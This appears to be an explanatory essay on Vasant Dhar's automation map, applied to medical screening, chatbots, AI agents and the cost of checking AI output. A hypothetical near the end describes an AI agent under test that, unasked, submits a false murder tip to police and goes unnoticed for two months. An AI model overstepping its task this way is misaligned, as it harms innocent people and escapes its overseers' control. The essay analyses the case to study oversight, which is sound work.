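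Real systems for predicting diabetes do fairly well at ranking people by risk. In *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm to estimate future risk of type 2 diabetes*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017) tested a British tool on the records of millions of patients. Its best version, which includes a blood sugar measurement, had a C statistic of 0.89 for women and 0.87 for men. The C statistic is roughly the chance that the tool gives a higher risk to a person who develops diabetes than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because it is not the percentage of people the tool classifies correctly, it should not be compared with Dhar's 75 to 80% for healthcare.

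There was already some evidence against the genomic part of Dhar's forecast. In *Genotype Score in Addition to Common Risk Factors for Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes* (2008), Meigs and colleagues added 18 genetic variants to a model that used age, weight, blood sugar and other routine measurements. The C statistic rose from 0.900 to 0.901. Newer genetic scores use far more variants and can do better, but their benefit is also limited because a blood sugar test already gives doctors much of the information they need.

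### Eye screening without a doctor

A different diabetes decision has crossed the frontier. High blood sugar can damage the retina, and in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for this damage without a doctor reading them. It is for people already diagnosed with diabetes, so it does not predict the disease.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%. Those rates would be far too low for a driverless car, but an error here does less harm. A false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, and a patient whose disease the system misses should have another test a year later.

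The system's value also depends on what care patients would get without it. When the agency authorised the system, it noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. For those patients, the alternative is no examination, so comparing the system with specialists would understate its value.

### Decisions that people and machines share

The automation frontier separates decisions for machines from decisions for people, but in much of medical AI, machines and people share a decision. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomised trial there of about 106,000 women tested an alternative in which AI software scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read most of the images, two read those with the highest scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

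The Lancet published the full results in January 2026, in Gommers and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the trial had found 44% fewer readings with AI.

Some cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, so finding more at screening is not in itself a benefit. A better measure of benefit is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, because these cancers tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that the new arrangement is no worse and saves a lot of work. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test how the software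 would do alone.

In effect, the trial split one decision in two. The software decided how many people should look at an image, and people decided whether to call the woman back. An error in the first decision does less harm because a radiologist can still catch it.

How the two judgements combine matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose that, for the 1,000 people in the diabetes example, a doctor and a machine each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity and make their errors independently.

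| Who gets further tests | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the machine flags | 20 | 180 | $1,036,000 |
| Anyone that either flags | 4 | 324 | $264,800 |
| Only those that both flag | 36 | 36 | $1,807,200 |

Adding a doctor can cut the cost by three-quarters or raise it by almost as much, depending on the rule for combining the doctor's decision with the machine's. Requiring the two to agree produces the fewest errors but the highest cost. If misses were cheap and false alarms expensive, the rules would rank in the opposite order by cost.

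In practice, the doctor's and the machine's errors are rarely independent, because a faint tumour or an unusual patient is hard for both. This reduces the gain from a second opinion. The second opinion also has to be careful. The Swedish radiologists examined the images themselves, whereas the remote worker in Michigan received a query from a stopped car and answered it incorrectly.

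## Chatbots and AI agents, and how later writers use the map

Dhar meant the map as a planning tool. In the Risk Management Magazine interview excerpted by NYU Stern, he said that companies without a framework for automation "may focus on the wrong problem or have wrong expectations". The US Army's Mad Scientist programme, which studies future warfare, has a page with the article's full text on the military network APAN. The page shows interest in the article, but not that anyone in the Army has used the map to sort decisions.

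Few researchers have used the map either, and only one paper, discussed below, applies it at any length. Many others weigh the chance of a mistake against its consequences, but that idea is much older than Dhar's article, so similar terms are not evidence that he influenced them.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) does not cite Dhar, but its survey bears on his vertical axis. The survey described 100 tasks to Americans recruited online and asked how much of each task AI should do. In the 992 usable responses, no task had an average preference for full automation. For tasks that people would ask someone else to do, willingness to delegate to AI had a correlation of 0.59 with trust in the machine's ability, but only −0.11 with how much harm a failure would cause, and the second figure was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of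 tests. People's preferences therefore followed something like predictability much more closely than the cost of an error. However, only about ten people rated each task, half as something to do themselves and half as something to ask another person to do, and all of them answered before ChatGPT existed.

### Hasan, Oettl and Samila on language models

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025), by three business-school researchers, does apply the map. It starts from an old principle that no model of any kind can be general, accurate and simple all at once. ChatGPT seems to break this rule because it handles almost any subject through a plain text box. The researchers argue that the complexity has only moved to engineers, compliance staff and the people who check the output. Bank of America's assistant Erica looks simple to its 42 million clients, but the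 bank's data scientists have made more than 50,000 updates to it.

They think accuracy is still the weak point. OpenAI's o3 model gave made-up answers to 33% of the questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. They call this limit an "accuracy ceiling" and use Dhar's map to show where it matters. They write that the map is a cross-section of their own framework if predictability stands for accuracy.

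They then sort office work by how serious a mistake would be. Where mistakes matter little, as in marketing copy or a first draft of code, language models greatly increase output. Where mistakes are moderately serious, as in replies to customers, the models produce many plausible versions and people spend their time choosing among them. Where mistakes are most serious, as in legal briefs and medical diagnoses, the models only help with research and ideas.

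Their business example is JPMorgan Chase. For low-risk work, the bank uses AI to cut call-centre costs and expects to need 10% fewer people in operational roles. For medium-risk work, a tool called Connect Coach helps 7,600 wealth advisers find material for client discussions 90% faster. For high-stakes work, specialised AI has cut the cost of checking clients' identities at the investment bank by 40%.

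Reading predictability as accuracy makes chatbots easier to evaluate. Nobody can say how much better than random a chatbot is at writing an email, but an editor can count the mistakes. However, accuracy alone does not show skill, since the program that approves every card payment is also almost always right.

The bank's figures measure savings and speed, so they do not test the map. Without an error rate or a cost per error, none of the three uses has a definite position on either axis. The researchers ranked the uses by risk themselves. AI even seems to have taken over part of the identity checks, which the map would leave to people, though Hasan and colleagues do not say who makes the final decision there.

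Two of their other placements are doubtful. They say that even small inaccuracies make full automation of driving impractical, but by June 2025 Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver for more than four years. They also put medical diagnosis among the tasks where models can only assist, yet they cite a study in which a language model diagnosed emergency-room patients more accurately than attending physicians. They conclude from it that the accuracy ceiling matters only in comparison with the people doing the job. By that standard, the serious harm a missed diagnosis can cause is a reason to use the model. Liability, rather than accuracy, may still stop hospitals from using it.

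Their best evidence comes from millions of conversations with AI, in which use was high among software developers and much lower among physicians and others in highly paid jobs with heavy liability. This fits the map, but physicians may also use chatbots less because they spend much of the day examining patients, which a chatbot can't do.

### One system, many tasks

A spam filter makes one kind of decision, so a single point on the map can represent it. A chatbot is harder to place because it may draft an apology and then answer a question about patent law, and it is not equally reliable at both. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which three AI tools answered 185 patent-law questions using a casebook. The graders found 14% of one tool's answers unacceptable, compared with 31% for Google's NotebookLM, which is designed for answering questions from documents. In another study they cite,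 models did 39% worse on average when users gave their instructions over several messages instead of all at once. Newer models have overtaken those tested, but the results show how much reliability can depend on the task and on how the user presents it.

An average hides these differences. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 1,000 customer questions, 900 routine and 100 unusual. It gets 1% of the routine questions and 30% of the unusual ones wrong. Each error costs the company $20, and each automated answer saves it $1.

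| What the chatbot answers | Errors | Cost of errors | Saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 39 | $780 | $1,000 | $220 |
| Only the 900 routine ones | 9 | $180 | $900 | $720 |

On average, the chatbot is below the automation frontier, so the company would let it answer every question. The company would gain more than three times as much if its staff answered the unusual ones.

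*The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, a 2019 study, found the same pattern in real data. An algorithm and people judged a set of images, and the algorithm made no errors on large groups of them. Results were better when the algorithm handled the cases where its predictions were most certain and people handled the rest than when either handled every case.

That method works only if a machine's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. Language models can be confident and wrong, and Hasan and colleagues report that the training that makes them more helpful can also make their confidence less reliable. In Dhar and Sedoc's test, rewording a question reversed ChatGPT's investment advice. A company may therefore know that its chatbot has strong and weak areas but not which kind a given question falls into.

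Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, scores a decision's risk by multiplying its impact by the lack of confidence in it. That confidence comes from outside the model and depends partly on the quality of the sources, whether they apply in the right jurisdiction and whether a person has validated the answer. He has tried the method only on simulated decisions. He also notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, left generative and agentic AI out of its 2026 guidance on model risk because the technology is new and changing fast.

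### Agents that choose their own actions

An AI agent acts by itself to reach a goal, for example by using software or websites. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, points out that a language model can describe an investment strategy, while an agent can also place the trades. The cost of a bad trade is easy to estimate, but the cost of an error by an agent told to "sort out my finances" depends on which actions it takes.

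The study distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured it, from the actions its tools make possible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar distinction and notes that the two vary independently. An agent that can only read a calendar may run without supervision, and one with access to a bank account may ask before every payment. The same model could power both agents, so its position on Dhar's map would depend on its tools and supervision as well as on how well it predicts.

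One response is to score the worst an agent could do. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's maximum possible harm from 1 to 10, its autonomy from 1 to 5, and its tools by severity. An agent that only looks up information scores 1 for harm, while an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. As Knight Capital's loss showed, a maximum is more useful than an average cost per error. But a maximum is easier to set for a trading account, which can have a limit, than for a web browser, which gives an agent access to forms on millions of websites.

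People set these limits partly by feel. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. They also cared whether they could undo an action, whether it was what they wanted, and whether they could later work out what had happened. The map could include reversibility in the cost per error, since a mistake that someone can undo does less harm, but it has no place for the other two concerns. The study recommends that software keep an agent's permissions separate from the user's request, and that limits stay in force when the agent changes its plan.

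### Copies of the same mistake

A thousand copies of one model answering questions tend to make the same mistakes, while a thousand employees make different ones. The average error rate may be the same, but a company that can handle 100 complaints a day may not survive a year's worth, 36,500, in one afternoon. An investor whose trades are linked has the same problem, and Knight's faulty installation showed how fast the problem can grow.

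Shared mistakes also weaken the cheapest safeguard, having one AI check another. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong. If a checker independently misses a tenth of those errors, 0.5% of all answers are undetected mistakes. If the checker is a copy that misses 60% of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, and also misses a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 3.2%. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that checking AI with AI creates false confidence for this reason.

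Using a different model as the checker should help, but it is uncertain how much, because models trained on similar data may share some blind spots. One advantage of using copies of the same model is that when engineers find a shared mistake, they can correct it in every copy at once.

### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues also use the term "automation frontier", but in a different sense from Dhar. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost of automation falls rapidly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verification falls slowly because it depends on human time and on how long results take to appear. They use these two costs to divide work into four zones.

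| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They argue that early commercial AI products were mostly in the safe zone because a user can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. The danger is in the runaway zone, where a company gains from using agents whose work nobody has checked, while other people bear part of the risk.

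The two frontiers can lead to different conclusions about the same system. High-frequency trading is acceptable under both, since each trade soon shows a profit or a loss. DBOT's company valuations take minutes to produce but years to verify, which would put them in the runaway zone. On Dhar's map, they might still be acceptable for an investor with many small holdings.

Dhar's framework can take in the cost of checking with a small change to the rule that the expected cost of errors must be less than the saving. Let v be the cost of checking one result and m the share of errors that the checker misses. Automation with checking then pays when

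v + e × m × C < B,

where e is the error rate, C the cost per error and B the saving from automation before checking.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses a similar formula and gives an invented example of a lender with 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that does harm costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures do harm, at an average cost of $1,275 per application. With human review, 15% do harm, at an average cost of $225, and the review itself costs $100. Automation would therefore have to save more than $1,275 per application with little oversight but only $325 with review, so adding review can move the lender across the frontier without any improvement in the model.

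Checking can also cost more than it is worth. The experts who graded the patent-law answers said reviewing them took longer than writing correct answers would have. If v is larger than B, automation with full checking loses money even if the machine makes no mistakes.

Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to get worse as well as relatively more expensive. Experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, and AI is taking over that work. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. In the formula, m would rise over time. The argument is theoretical, and its conclusion that the gap between what AI can do and what people can check will widen assumes that verification stays tied to human time. But software tests can check code, and a proof checker can confirm a long mathematical proof without a person reading it. The argument applies better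 to legal advice, business strategy and other work for which no such test exists.

People can also check a sample. A few hundred cases are enough to measure the error rate when errors are frequent, but they will probably not include an edge case.

### A false tip to the police

A hypothetical case combines several of these difficulties. Suppose a company gives an AI agent live internet access while testing it on a task unrelated to the police. The agent finds a police website about unsolved murders and submits a false tip, and nobody at the company notices for two months.

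Sending the police information about a murder belongs in the upper left of Dhar's map, so people would clearly make that decision under his framework. A model without evidence about the crime can only produce guesses, and a believable but false one could send detectives after an innocent person.

That answer is correct but would not prevent the tip, because nobody asked for a tip. A manager uses the map by listing decisions and choosing which to delegate, but an agent with web access can take actions that were never on the list. The relevant decision is whether to give a model live internet access during a test, and the cost per error of that decision has to account for everything the model might do online, from a harmless search to a false accusation.

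A delay in noticing errors is a separate problem, because the map treats an error as a single event with a fixed cost. An error that nobody notices can do more harm every day, and the agent may repeat it. Srivastava and Sah measure automation by scoring a system on who makes the decision, how easily people can override it and how quickly they notice a failure, and they use the worst of the three scores. By that measure, an off switch helps little if people take two months to notice the failure. They illustrate their formula with Knight Capital's loss but leave testing it on incident data to later work.

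The company could respond by cutting off live internet access during tests. This would reduce the harm an error could do, which is a move down on Dhar's map, but it would not make the model more accurate, which would be a move to the right. The company might be slow to take this step, because much of the burden of a false tip falls on the police, who had no part in the decision to run the test.

### Dhar's answer in 2025

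By 2025 Dhar was discussing chatbots and agents himself. He told Baker that current AI systems are designed to make sense and "not designed to be truthful". Companies add truthfulness afterwards by paying large numbers of people to mark answers as wrong or inappropriate and then adjusting the model. He considers "hallucination" a misleading word for a chatbot's false statements, because the model generates its true statements in the same way.

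Dhar's map leaves out how hard errors are to notice. A failed trade shows up as a loss, but a plausible false answer from a chatbot looks just like a true one. Fluency makes errors harder to catch, so a more polished model can take more work to check even if it makes fewer errors.

In an interview with Fischer, in *Thinking with Machines with Vasant Dhar*, Dhar said, "In physical health, I'm very optimistic. In mental health, not so." His optimism comes from the prospect of better records. He told Baker that two experienced urologists could not explain his high PSA level, a blood marker used in prostate care, and that he would like a doctor to be able to tell him what happened to thousands of patients with the same history. With such records, people could measure a machine's error rate. In mental health, it is harder to say what counts as an error, and the conversation itself can cause harm.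 Dhar mentioned a boy who believed that a chatbot was encouraging him to kill himself, and he worries about children who think a machine cares about them.

Lubars and Tan's respondents were less willing to give AI a role in treating depression than in treating flu, and least willing to give it one in treating cancer. They seem to have judged by how serious the illness was, as the map would suggest, whereas Dhar is concerned with the relationship between the patient and the machine.

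On governance, Dhar told Baker that society has to decide where to restrict machines, what obligations come with using them, and what rights they have, if any. His example of a restriction is a ban on robots arresting people at home for unpaid taxes. He would want this ban even if the robots became more accurate, because of the kind of society it protects. In effect, he concedes a limit of the map, on which any decision can eventually cross the frontier if the machine becomes good enough.

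The obligations Dhar proposes for chatbots fit the map better. He wants chatbots to carry something like a doctor's or therapist's duty of care, and the law to say who is liable when they cause harm. Liability raises the cost of an error for the company that runs the machine, which moves the decision up the map. In 2016 he stressed the opposite movement, because he expected limits on liability to help driverless cars. The two positions are compatible, but his emphasis has changed from making automation affordable to making its operators pay for harm.

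The map does not cover machines' rights. Dhar imagines an agent that runs a business so well that it carries on after its owner dies, and asks whether the agent could sign contracts or hire and fire the board. He suggests the corporation, which has some legal rights without being a person, as a possible model, but does not settle the question. He also asks whether people could simply turn such machines off. Dhar took this for granted in his 2016 map, where a decision that moved back above the frontier would return to people.
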